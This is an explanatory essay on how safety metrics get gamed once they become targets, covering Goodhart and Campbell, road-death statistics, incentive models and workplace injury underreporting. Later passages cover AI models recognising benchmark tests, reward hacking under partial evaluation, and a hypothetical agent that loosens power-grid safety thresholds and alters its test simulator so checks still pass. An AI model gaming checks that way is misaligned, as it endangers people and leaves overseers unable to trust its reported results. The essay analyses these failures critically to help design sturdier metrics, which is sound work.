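# How safety metrics are gamed once they become targets, and how to design ones that resist it

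## What happens when a safety metric becomes a target

Governments, companies and laboratories judge safety largely by numbers: injuries per hours worked, grams of pollutant per kilometre, tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided, the share of test cases that an AI model handles safely. They use these numbers to compare factories or products, to track progress, and to decide who gets a licence, a contract or a bonus. When such a decision depends on a number, whoever produces the number tends to change their behaviour, and the number can then improve while the danger it stands for stays the same.

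A restaurant owner who wants her cooks to burn themselves less often might count the entries in the accident book. The burns are the *outcome*, the real harm or risk she cares about. The count is a *metric*, a number that people take to show how safe something is or how much a risk has fallen. While nothing depends on the count, the cooks have no particular reason to leave a burn out. If the owner then promises a bonus for every month without an entry, the metric becomes a *target*, which means that reward, penalty, approval or reputation depends on it. Some cooks may buy longer oven gloves, but others may stop recording their burns. The second response is *gaming*, which means improving the metric by means that do not improve the outcome. Gaming need not break any law or rule. For example, if the accident book never defined a burn, the head cook could decide to count only blisters.

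Suppose the owner also tracks how many burn dressings the kitchen reorders. Nobody's bonus depends on this number, and nobody knows that she checks it. It is a *held-out measure*, a second measurement of the same outcome that carries no reward and that the people being measured cannot prepare for. If the entries in the accident book stop but the dressings run out as fast as before, staff are probably still getting burned and not recording it, which she could not have learned from the book alone.

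### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular wording

The general observation has two origins, neither of them in safety. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure money, and each country chose the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England at the time, describes this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog. Some weakening was expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures that countries had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any such statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and he named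 the law after himself. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the next year, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to it. Goodhart meant the line half as a joke, and by his own description it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to the same problem from the evaluation of government social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), first presented in 1974, he stated two "pessimistic laws". The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the "more apt" the indicator is to distort the activity it should monitor.

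Campbell's police example shows a target corrupting both a statistic and the work it measures. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. They could easily raise it by not recording a citizen's complaint until the crime had been solved. Campbell also drew on Jerome Skolnick's fieldwork to describe how plea bargaining raised the rate. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false, which would have meant that police closed those cases while the real burglars were still free.

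In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. In their defence, they pointed out that the contract defined the goal as a better score on that test. Campbell also describes the body count in Vietnam, a more careful metric that the US military adopted because earlier estimates of enemy casualties were inflated and nobody could verify them. Commanders then judged battalions by the body count, and having bodies to count became a military aim in itself.

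Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", and he claimed the laws only for the United States "at least". His point also differs a little from Goodhart's, as Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, explains. Campbell was writing about people who exploit a measure, Goodhart about a statistical inference that fails once the rules change. (Later writers have split the failure more finely, among them Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*.)

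The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities. The surrounding passage, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reproduces, is about examinations. She argues that the more everyone expects a good result, the less the result distinguishes between candidates.

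Strathern's version is easier to remember than the originals but also more absolute. Goodhart wrote of a tendency, and Campbell of a pressure that grows with use. Even Goodhart's wording may be too strong. Unintended Consequences quotes an objection from the writer Noah Smith, who points out that people who wash their hands more spread less disease, and that this stayed true after governments began promoting hand-washing by law. Hand-washing prevents infection, so pushing people to do more of it works. But kitchen staff can tick a log sheet to say they have washed when they haven't. Whether a metric stays useful as a target seems to depend on how closely it is tied to the outcome and how easily people can change the metric without changing the outcome, both of which depend partly on its design.

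### Four reasons a number can improve

When a safety metric improves, the outcome it measures may really have improved, the change may be due to chance, someone may have changed a definition or reporting practice for honest reasons, or someone may have gamed the metric.

Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross applied most of this list to a real case. In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, the most in any year of the decade so far. Two days before Christmas, the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that anyone convicted of a first speeding offence would lose their licence for thirty days. In 1956 deaths fell to 284, and Ribicoff claimed that the crackdown had saved forty lives. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), Campbell and Ross asked what else could have caused the fall.

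Chance could have produced a good part of the fall. If the true risk had stayed constant at about 300 deaths a year, and deaths struck independently, the yearly count would still typically vary by about 17 in either direction (the square root of 300). The difference between two neighbouring years would typically be about 24 in either direction, and it would reach 40 or more in roughly one pair of years in ten. Road deaths often come several to a crash, which makes the real swings larger. Connecticut's rise from 1954 to 1955 was more than twice the size of the fall that Ribicoff celebrated.

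Regression to the mean, a subtler form of chance, also played a part. An unusually bad year is usually bad partly through bad luck, which rarely repeats, so the next year tends to be better whatever anyone does. Ribicoff acted because 1955 was so bad, and he would probably have seen some improvement if he had done nothing. Rhode Island, one of the four neighbouring states that Campbell and Ross used for comparison, had a steeper fall than Connecticut in 1956. Officials can use this effect to game a metric. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, drew the cynical corollary that an administrator who needs a favourable result, valid or not, should start the programme in the worst year and the worst place.

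Honest changes in record-keeping can shift a metric more than most real effects do. Campbell and Ross note that recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when responsibility for recording them passed from the local police to the national civil service. Such changes can make a metric look better or worse. Scottish police recorded many serious road injuries as slight until they changed their reporting method in 2019. This complicated *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK*, which compared casualties before and after the speed limit was lowered. Reclassifying slight injuries as serious lowers the slight-injury count and raises the serious-injury count, even if the crashes are the same. Campbell and Ross found no sign of such a change in Connecticut.

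Probably nobody gamed the count of road deaths, since a death is hard to hide. The speeding figures were easier to distort. Ribicoff was also encouraged by a drop in speeding violations, which did fall as a share of all traffic violations. Drivers may have slowed down, but police and prosecutors who thought the new penalty harsh may also have overlooked minor cases or charged drivers with something else. Reduced charges were already common before the crackdown. In three months of Hartford police court records, at most half of those first charged with speeding were prosecuted for it. Police and prosecutors would have been acting out of mercy, not to improve the statistics, but they would still have lowered the figure. The motive was less innocent in another of Campbell's cases, President Nixon's crackdown on crime. Campbell wrote that its main effect was on the crime statistics, because police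 under-recorded offences and downgraded them to less serious categories.

Governor Ribicoff's estimate of forty lives saved was never sound, but the crackdown may have had some effect. Connecticut's deaths kept falling every year to 1959, and its death rate fell faster than that of the four neighbouring states combined. In Rhode Island the rate rose again after 1956. Regression to the mean can explain one good year after a bad one, but it can hardly explain a gap that widened for three more years. Campbell and Ross still found "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was the cause. A year later, Campbell was willing to conclude from the same widening gap that it had had some effect.

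### Why one number cannot settle it

All four explanations can produce the same decline in the figures. A test of statistical significance helps only with chance, and Campbell estimated that such tests address at most one of about fifteen threats to a valid conclusion. To check the other explanations, an investigator needs information from outside the series. Figures from comparable places help separate a real effect from a shared trend, and the history of the recording rules shows whether the definition changed. A second measurement that the gamers did not control helps detect gaming. Campbell's police example was so hard to check because no independent record of the complaints existed.

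A related statistic can sometimes show whether a change in a metric is real. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty thefts rose sharply, as he had predicted, because his officers began to record complaints they used to ignore. Murders, which are much harder to leave out of the records, barely changed. For Connecticut, Campbell suggested a purpose-built check, which was to film highway traffic for five minutes at a few hundred random times and places each year. Nobody made the films, which would have given a good held-out measure of speed at moderate cost because no driver, police officer or judge could have prepared for them.

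A second source can also expose errors that involve no gaming. French police figures for people admitted to hospital after road accidents ran between 26,000 and 30,000 a year from 2010 to 2017. *Estimated number of seriously injured road users admitted to hospital in France* uses hospital records to put the figure at about 100,000. After 2013, serious injuries rose strongly in the hospital data while deaths stayed fairly level, so an official who watched only deaths would have missed the change. Disagreement between two sources is a reason to investigate, though it does not show which one is right or why.

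The second source has to stay free of reward, because even a held-out measure becomes a target once budgets depend on it. Campbell gave an example from Chicago, where elaborate precautions protected the vote counts and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

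### Why safety is especially exposed

Serious harm is rare, which makes it a poor measure of safety. A chemical plant with a true risk of one death every twenty years has a 61 per cent chance of going a decade without a death. If the risk were twice as high, the chance would still be 37 per cent. A decade without a death is therefore weak evidence that a plant has the lower risk, and few regulators can wait that long anyway. So people track things they can observe more often, such as minor injuries, near misses, vehicle speeds or failed tests. Manheim remarks that what is easy to measure is rarely the same as what is important, but in safety this substitution is almost unavoidable. People game the metric by exploiting the gap this creates between it and the outcome.

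The second weakness is that the party being measured often supplies the number. Employers log their own injuries, manufacturers prepare the cars for the test, and police forces record the complaints used to calculate their clearance rates. Goodhart also noticed that authorities who set a target often want to show it has been met, so they may tolerate manipulation.

Most of the evidence about safety metrics that become targets comes from four cases. Employers record workplace injuries, but when bonuses and contracts depend on the injury rate, some injuries go unrecorded or are put in a milder category. Carbon credits reward projects for avoiding emissions, and the amount avoided depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and weakened the pollution controls when the car wasn't being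 tested. AI developers publish scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases. These cases may already be in a model's training data, or the model may identify them as a test.

Anyone who adopts a safety metric has to decide what to count, what to compare it with, how to test, where and when to measure, who does the measuring, what to reward and how to check the result. The sections below cover these decisions in that order and discuss each case under the decision that failed. An easier step, before any of these decisions, is to list every way the number could improve with no gain in safety.

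## Listing how the number could improve without safety improving

Manheim calls this exercise "pre-gaming". Before adopting a metric, its designer imagines how people could game it and changes the design to prevent that. The people who will supply the number should probably take part, because they often know its weak points better than the designer does. In his economics Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls learning this in his first job. The Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom had built a planning model to help headquarters divide investment money among its 20 to 30 factories, and it sent him to collect the data. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. After some months he advised the company to give up the model, partly because he no longer trusted the data.

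### Six routes to a better number

The table lists six common ways to improve a safety metric without improving safety. The last one involves a *baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened without the action that someone wants credit for.

| Route | Example | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold or falsify reports | A cook burns her hand and leaves it out of the accident book | Who else sees the event and could record it independently? |
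| Reclassify cases | A supervisor logs a broken finger as a first-aid case | Did a neighbouring category grow as this one shrank? |
| Behave well only under test | A driver slows down for a speed camera and then speeds up | Would the result be the same at a time and place that nobody announced? |
| Move effort to what is measured | An inspector with a quota of visits skips the complicated sites | What would people stop doing if they cared only about this number? |
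| Select favourable cases | A surgeon with a published death rate turns away the sickest patients | Which cases dropped out of the count, and how risky were they? |
| Inflate the baseline | A company claims credit for avoiding pollution it never planned to emit | Who estimated what would have happened otherwise, and do they gain from a high estimate? |

Changing when events are recorded or carried out is another way to improve the number. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned a bonus only if earnings rose from one year to the next. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them. A site manager could similarly protect an injury-free quarter by dating an accident to the following month. Manheim would also ask whether the people who administer a metric,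 as well as those it covers, can change the data.

### Why people take one route and not another

A list of routes does not show which ones people will use, a problem Holmström later worked on with the economist Paul Milgrom. In older economic models of incentives, a worker had one kind of effort to give. A stronger reward produced more of it, and the main drawback was that the worker's pay then depended partly on luck. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a worker with several tasks, or one task with several aspects, so that rewarding one also draws attention away from the others. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to respond by neglecting curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

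Holmstrom and Milgrom found that it is sometimes best to pay no bonus. Suppose a refinery can measure whether its maintenance crew finishes jobs on time but not how carefully the crew works, and that careless maintenance is worthless even when it is on time. They proved that, for a home-repair contractor in the same position, a fixed wage beats any pay that rises or falls in proportion to punctuality. A crew on a fixed wage gains nothing by favouring speed over care, so it will divide its time as the refinery asks. With even a small bonus for punctuality, it will put all its time into finishing punctually. The proof assumes that speed and care compete for the same hours and that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. If the crew would otherwise do nothing, a fixed wage looks much worse.

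Employers can also restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured task, or split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers do better by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with a strong incentive, and the rest to another. At the refinery, one team could earn a bonus for output while a separate team on a fixed wage inspected the equipment.

### The model with numbers

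Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers effort that only raises the metric, such as manipulating the accounts. A simplified version shows when gaming displaces real work.

A site manager puts effort *a* into real safety and effort *g* into gaming the metric. Each unit of real effort adds one point to both the outcome and the metric, while each unit of gaming adds *k* points only to the metric. The metric is therefore *a* + *kg*, and the outcome is *a*. The manager earns a reward *b* for each point of the metric.

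Suppose first that each kind of effort has its own cost, so that the total cost is (*a*² + *g*²)/2. Gibbons solves a general form of this case. The manager adds each kind of effort until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. The next unit of real effort costs *a* and earns *b*, so *a* = *b*. The next unit of gaming costs *g* and earns *kb*, so *g* = *kb*. If *b* is 1 and *k* is 2, the manager supplies one unit of real effort and two of gaming, so the metric is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the outcome is 1.

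Now suppose the two kinds of effort compete for the same hours, so the cost, (*a* + *g*)²/2, depends only on their total. The manager then puts every hour into whichever kind earns more, which is gaming whenever *k* exceeds 1. When *k* is 2, real effort falls to zero, gaming is again 2, the metric is 4 and the outcome is 0.

| Cost of effort | *k* | Real effort | Gaming | Metric | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
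| Separate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Separate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Shared | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Shared | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With separate costs, lowering *k* to 0.5 makes the site no safer but brings the metric much closer to the truth. With shared costs, it raises the outcome from 0 to 1, because the manager stops gaming once *k* drops below 1, but the metric falls from 4 to 1. An official who had just made gaming harder would see the metric fall just as the site became safer, and might well conclude that the reform had failed.

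Most real cases probably lie between the two versions. Leaving an injury out of a log takes no time away from repairing a guard rail, whereas engineers who tune an engine for the official test have less time to tune it for the road. Even partial competition between gaming and real work can be enough to stop the real work. If the cost is (*a*² + *g*²)/2 plus an extra *ag*/2, a *k* of 2 is just enough to reduce real effort to zero.

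A larger reward does not fix the problem. With separate costs, doubling *b* doubles both real effort and gaming, so the metric stays at 1 + *k*² times the outcome. With shared costs and *k* above 1, doubling *b* only increases gaming. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally falls short of the ideal, even for a worker who does not mind risk. With separate costs, if a point of outcome is worth 1 and gaming only wastes effort, Gibbons's formula gives a best reward of 1/(1 + *k*²), which is 0.2 when *k* is 2 and 0.8 when *k* is 0.5. Setting *b* at 1 when *k* is 2 leads the manager to spend effort costing 2.5 on an outcome worth 1.

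Gibbons, drawing on later work by Baker, argues that a good metric is one that leads people to take valuable actions. He warns against judging a metric by how closely it has tracked the outcome in the past, which is often how people choose one. At a bus depot, for example, a mild winter lowers both the number of slips that staff report and the number of bones they break. The two figures would move together over the years, but a bonus for few reported slips could still teach staff not to report them. It is more useful to look for designs that lower *k*, as random inspections and undisclosed criteria can.

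### Four ways a metric and an outcome come apart

The multitask model assumes that someone gains by gaming the metric. Metrics also fail when nobody intends harm. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law.

*Regressional* Goodhart is a form of regression to the mean. Anyone who selects for a good score also selects for lucky error. A company that hires the contractor with the lowest injury rate out of fifty is selecting partly for luck. If luck accounts for half the variance between contractors, one whose measured rate is two injuries below average probably has a true rate only about one below. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the easiest to correct, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, because a statistician can estimate the error and discount the score to match.

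In *extremal* Goodhart, people push the metric into a range where its old relationship with the outcome no longer holds. Operators in a control room with very few alarms will miss faults, so adding alarms makes it safer, but at several hundred alarms an hour the operators stop reading them. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. A crane operator who relied on it would underestimate the wind when it was most dangerous.

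*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve an outcome by raising a metric that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Well-run building sites may hold many safety briefings and have few accidents because their managers are careful. If a regulator orders every site to hold more briefings, the count will rise, but careless managers won't become more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Informative answers tend to be long, so longer answers may be better on average, but a developer who selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

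*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party whose goals differ from the regulator's. That party may exploit a metric that already exists, as in Campbell's cases, or the reward may create the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, if a factory paid workers for each hazard they reported, they might loosen guard rails in order to report them.

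Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart can occur without any intent to deceive, although Manheim and Garrabrant also use "causal" for cases where the person in charge alters the metric directly, which may well be deliberate, as when a teacher changes marks. Adversarial Goodhart need not involve deceit either, since a crew that rushes its work to earn a punctuality bonus is openly doing what the bonus rewards.

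In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that each variant needs evidence of its own mechanism, not just a symptom. A suspicious score is therefore not enough to identify the variant. For the contractor with the low injury rate, an investigator could check whether the next year's rate is closer to the average. For the alarms, she could compare missed faults at moderate and very high alarm rates. For the briefings, she could require more of them at some sites and compare accidents there with accidents at the other sites. For hidden injuries, she would need a held-out measure, such as hospital records.

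### When pushing a metric does harm

An imperfect metric may still be worth optimizing. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the metric as the true goal plus an error. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving on average as scores rise, even though the metric becomes a poor guide to differences among the very top cases. They call this "benign".

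The result changes when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few are enormous compared with the rest. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting for ever higher scores drives the goal towards its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found that the metric and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how pushing the metric becomes useless and then harmful as the tail grows heavier.

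A hypothetical safety award shows how this can happen. Suppose that ten of 1,000 factories record no injuries because nobody there keeps the log, while the rest keep honest logs and record at least a few. If the 500 factories with the lowest recorded rates win the award, 2 per cent of the winners keep no log. That share rises to 10 per cent if only 100 win, and to 100 per cent if only ten win. If those ten are also more dangerous than average, the most exclusive award rewards worse-than-average safety. A regulator would do better to inspect the factories with the best scores before rewarding them. The mathematics here doesn't include deliberate gaming, which could easily produce enormous errors.

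*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. The quality of a system's work has many aspects, and developers evaluate only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that a system with limited effort that responds at least partly to the evaluation will generally put less effort into the unevaluated aspects than its developer would want. The result does not apply if the evaluation covers every aspect, which they consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI. It weakens if the unevaluated aspects tend to improve along with the evaluated ones.

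Coverage also gets harder as developers give a system more tools, because tools can interact. If every pair matters, ten tools require 55 checks (one for each tool and one for each of the 45 pairs), and a hundred require 5,050. A developer who wrote five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55 needed for ten tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 needed for a hundred. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable system will start to produce work that is harder to evaluate. If so, evaluation might not keep up even as it improves.

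*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both parts of the score look good, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

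They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed score for outcomes will do catastrophically badly unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she wants. One condition is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. In a second theorem, the agent can generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. That assumption seems too pessimistic for many safety problems, since someone who dislikes one kind of blackout will usually dislike another. They also prove that even a little information about the goal is enough to construct a score that leads to better outcomes than the starting point, provided that the agent optimises it only moderately.

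The grid example also shows that any checklist is limited, because a designer can usually block a loophole once she has found it but cannot list them all in advance. The more capable the party trying to raise the number, the more likely it is to find one she missed.

### How large is *k*?

How much people game a metric depends on how hard gaming is for them compared with real improvement. Algebra can show this, but finding the size of *k* for a particular metric requires evidence. *k* reflects more than time and money, because guilt and the fear of getting caught also discourage gaming, and both vary from person to person. Firms do seem to take such differences into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), which examined the contracts of managers at car dealerships, found that distortion and the potential for manipulation had important effects on how firms designed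 incentives. This shows that employers respond to the problem, but it doesn't measure *k*.

A held-out measure allows a rough estimate of *k*. Suppose recorded injuries fall by 50 per cent after a company introduces a bonus, while hospital records show a real fall of 10 per cent. The metric has improved five times as much as the outcome. If the bonus caused both changes and the separate-cost version fits, that ratio equals 1 + *k*², so *k* is 2. If the hospital records show no fall, either staff have replaced real effort with gaming or the bonus never produced any real effort.

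## Choosing what to count: workplace injury rates

Workplace injuries are a good place to look for gaming because the same injury can show up in several sources. The employer should log it, the worker may claim compensation for it, and she will probably remember it if a researcher asks. Researchers in the United States have compared these sources many times and found large gaps between them, but it is harder to say how much of the gaps is due to gaming.

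### Two rates and what they leave out

Most employers summarize their safety record with one of two rates. The *lost-time injury rate* covers injuries that cause at least a day or shift off work. The *total recordable injury rate* (TRIR) also covers injuries that need medical treatment beyond first aid, knock the worker unconscious, or lead to restricted duties or a transfer to another job.

Lost-time injury rate = lost-time injuries × 1,000,000 ÷ hours worked

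TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a TRIR of 3 means roughly three injuries a year per 100 workers. Some companies also use 200,000 hours for the lost-time rate, which makes the same record look five times better than a rate per million hours would. British companies tend to use the lost-time rate and American companies tend to use TRIR, according to Cooper's trade-press review of both, *Take with a large pinch of salt*.

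What happens after an injury can matter as much to these rates as the injury itself:

| After a worker cuts her hand | Lost-time rate | TRIR |
|---|---|---|
| She stays at home the next day | Counts | Counts |
| She does light duties the next day | Does not count | Counts |
| She has stitches and goes back to her normal job | Does not count | Counts |
| A first-aider closes the cut with an adhesive strip | Does not count | Does not count |

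Many people have a stake in these figures. Clients use TRIR to choose contractors, companies use it to judge managers, and investors see it in annual reports. Hallowell, Oguz Erkal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks*, found it in 80 per cent of 40 corporate sustainability reports, mostly from construction and energy companies. (They picked the sample for convenience, so the share among all companies may differ.)

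### What a bonus for a low rate pays for

Suppose a shipyard's 500 employees work a million hours in a year and have two lost-time injuries, a rate of 2.0 per million hours. If injuries occur independently and the risk is constant, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the yard could be very safe or quite dangerous. If one of the two injured workers had spent the next few days sorting bolts in the stores instead of resting at home, the yard would have reported a rate of 1.0 for the same injuries.

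TRIR includes more cases, but usually still too few to measure risk precisely. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical companies. One has 7 recordable injuries in 980,000 hours, a TRIR of 1.4, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a TRIR of 0.8. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but their confidence intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap. If both companies had the same true risk, the smaller one would do at least this badly about one time in seven. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to report a TRIR of 1.0 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.05.

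This matters a great deal once pay depends on the rate. Suppose a site averages five recordable injuries a year, and its manager earns a bonus whenever the number falls from one year to the next. If nothing about the site changes, she will still earn the bonus in about 44 per cent of years. Making the site a fifth safer raises her chance that year to about 56 per cent, and so does leaving one injury out of the log without changing anything else. Improving safety that much might require new machine guards and months of training, whereas omitting the injury requires only a conversation. In the earlier model, *k* is therefore large here.

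Hallowell and colleagues warn that companies that use TRIR to evaluate performance are probably "rewarding nothing more than random variation". That seems right for a single site or a small contractor, but it is too strong for a company with hundreds of recordable injuries a year, which could detect a large change in its rate.

### Four ways to lower the rate

The simplest way to lower a recorded injury rate is not to report injuries. Often the worker makes this choice, and the employer cannot log an injury that nobody mentions. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies in which between 20 and 91 per cent of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or to the compensation system. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The highest figure is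 the share of nursing-home workers with low back pain who did not claim compensation for it. In one study of surgical trainees, 29 per cent had not reported needlestick injuries. Workers' reasons, which can apply even where no bonus is at stake, included fear, the time that reporting takes, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job.

The second way is to treat the injury as first aid. Under American rules a cut is recordable if it is closed with stitches but not if it is closed with adhesive strips, so a supervisor who drives an injured worker to a friendly clinic can influence both the treatment and the injury rate. Cooper describes this boundary as a grey area that companies often exploit. He also cites a 2015 study by Britain's safety regulator, in which 25 per cent of the injuries that employers had reported as less serious were major, and 10 per cent of those reported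 as major were less serious. Some of this misreporting must be confusion, because employers who only wanted to look good would not overstate injuries.

Employers can also move the worker to light duty, which takes the case out of the lost-time rate but leaves it in TRIR. Light duty may be good for the worker, who keeps her wages and routine, or it may mean sitting in a canteen with a broken ankle so that the site can keep its record. The log entry is the same either way. The DART rate, which many American companies already calculate, combines cases with days away, restricted duties and transfers, which removes the reward for moving cases between these categories.

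Using contractors is a fourth way to lower an injury rate without making work safer. In the United States, an employer who supervises temporary workers from day to day must log their injuries, but a contractor who supervises its own crew keeps its own log. A refinery can therefore lower its own rate by hiring a contractor for its most dangerous maintenance. Many employers also get the rule for temporary workers wrong. *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey* (Wuellner and Bonauto, 2014) reports interviews with record-keepers at workplaces in Washington State. Of the 53 workplaces that used and supervised temporary workers, only 19 would have logged those workers' injuries correctly. A client can keep the use of contractors from distorting its rate by counting every injury and every hour worked on the site, whoever employs the worker.

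Clients who ask contractors for their injury rates also put pressure on them to keep those rates low. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed manufacturers in 2010 for *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Among those that did contract work, 38 per cent of firms whose clients had asked for their injury rates rewarded workers for low rates, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Larger firms are more likely to offer these rewards and may also be more likely to be asked for their rates, so firm size may explain some of the difference.

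### How many injuries are missing?

In *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), Pransky, Snyder and colleagues surveyed and interviewed workers doing similar tasks at three industrial facilities. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year. Over 85 per cent had experienced symptoms they linked to work, 50 per cent had persistent problems, and 30 per cent had lost time or worked under restrictions because of them.

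The 30 per cent is the most useful figure to compare with the 5 per cent, because lost time or restricted work is usually recordable if the job caused the problem, whereas an ache alone need not be. The comparison still suggests that at least five in six such cases were missing. The facilities were not typical, though, and the workers judged for themselves whether their jobs had caused their problems. Managers there wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries, and some misunderstood what they had to record. Pransky and colleagues concluded that the safety incentives had an indirect but significant effect on reporting. They also acknowledged that a firmer answer would need similar workplaces for comparison, or data from before and after an incentive began.

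Compensation claims give a better estimate for ordinary employers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers each year about the injuries in their logs, and researchers in Washington State checked the survey for 2002 to 2011 against claims that should have appeared in it. *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) reports that only about 70 per cent did. Fractures and bruises were more likely to appear than sprains and strains, possibly because less visible injuries are easier to overlook or leave out.

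Honest error was clearly a common reason for the missing 30 per cent, so it would be wrong to treat the whole gap as gaming. The Washington researchers went back to 103 workplaces and asked about 171 missing claims. For 45 per cent of the claims, the employer's log was wrong, typically because someone had misread the rules, forgotten the case or never received the information. Another 15 per cent came from mistakes in filling in the survey. About 35 per cent were mismatches between the two systems, and some of these cases did not belong in the employer's log. Wuellner and Bonauto checked 110 workplaces against recording rules and found that 90 per cent broke at least one. The figures for missing claims may understate gaming, because an employer who had hidden an injury on purpose would be unlikely to tell a state researcher.

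Compensation claims are also an incomplete check. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made Using Data from a Large Insurance Provider* cites an earlier comparison of records from six states, in which the federal survey missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries and the compensation systems missed over 180,000. About 69,000 injuries were missing from both. Employers' insurance premiums can also depend on claims, which gives employers a reason to keep claims down.

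Missing cases matter less for tracking a trend if the missing share stays the same. If employers log 70 per cent of injuries every year, a 10 per cent fall in the log means a 10 per cent fall in injuries. But if the share they log drops from 80 to 70 per cent, the recorded rate falls by an eighth even if injuries are just as frequent. The Washington researchers saw under-reporting rise slightly over their ten years. A bonus scheme that changes the share of injuries people report would also make the trend misleading.

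### Do rewards and punishments change reporting?

*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of apprentice carpenters at training schools in and around Chicago and St Louis. Of those approached, 85 per cent replied, giving 1,020 responses. Fewer than half said that workers on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time, and 31 per cent said rarely or never.

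At sites that disciplined workers for getting hurt, or threatened to, 24 per cent of apprentices said that injuries were usually reported, compared with 48 per cent at other sites. Only about 70 apprentices worked at such sites, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

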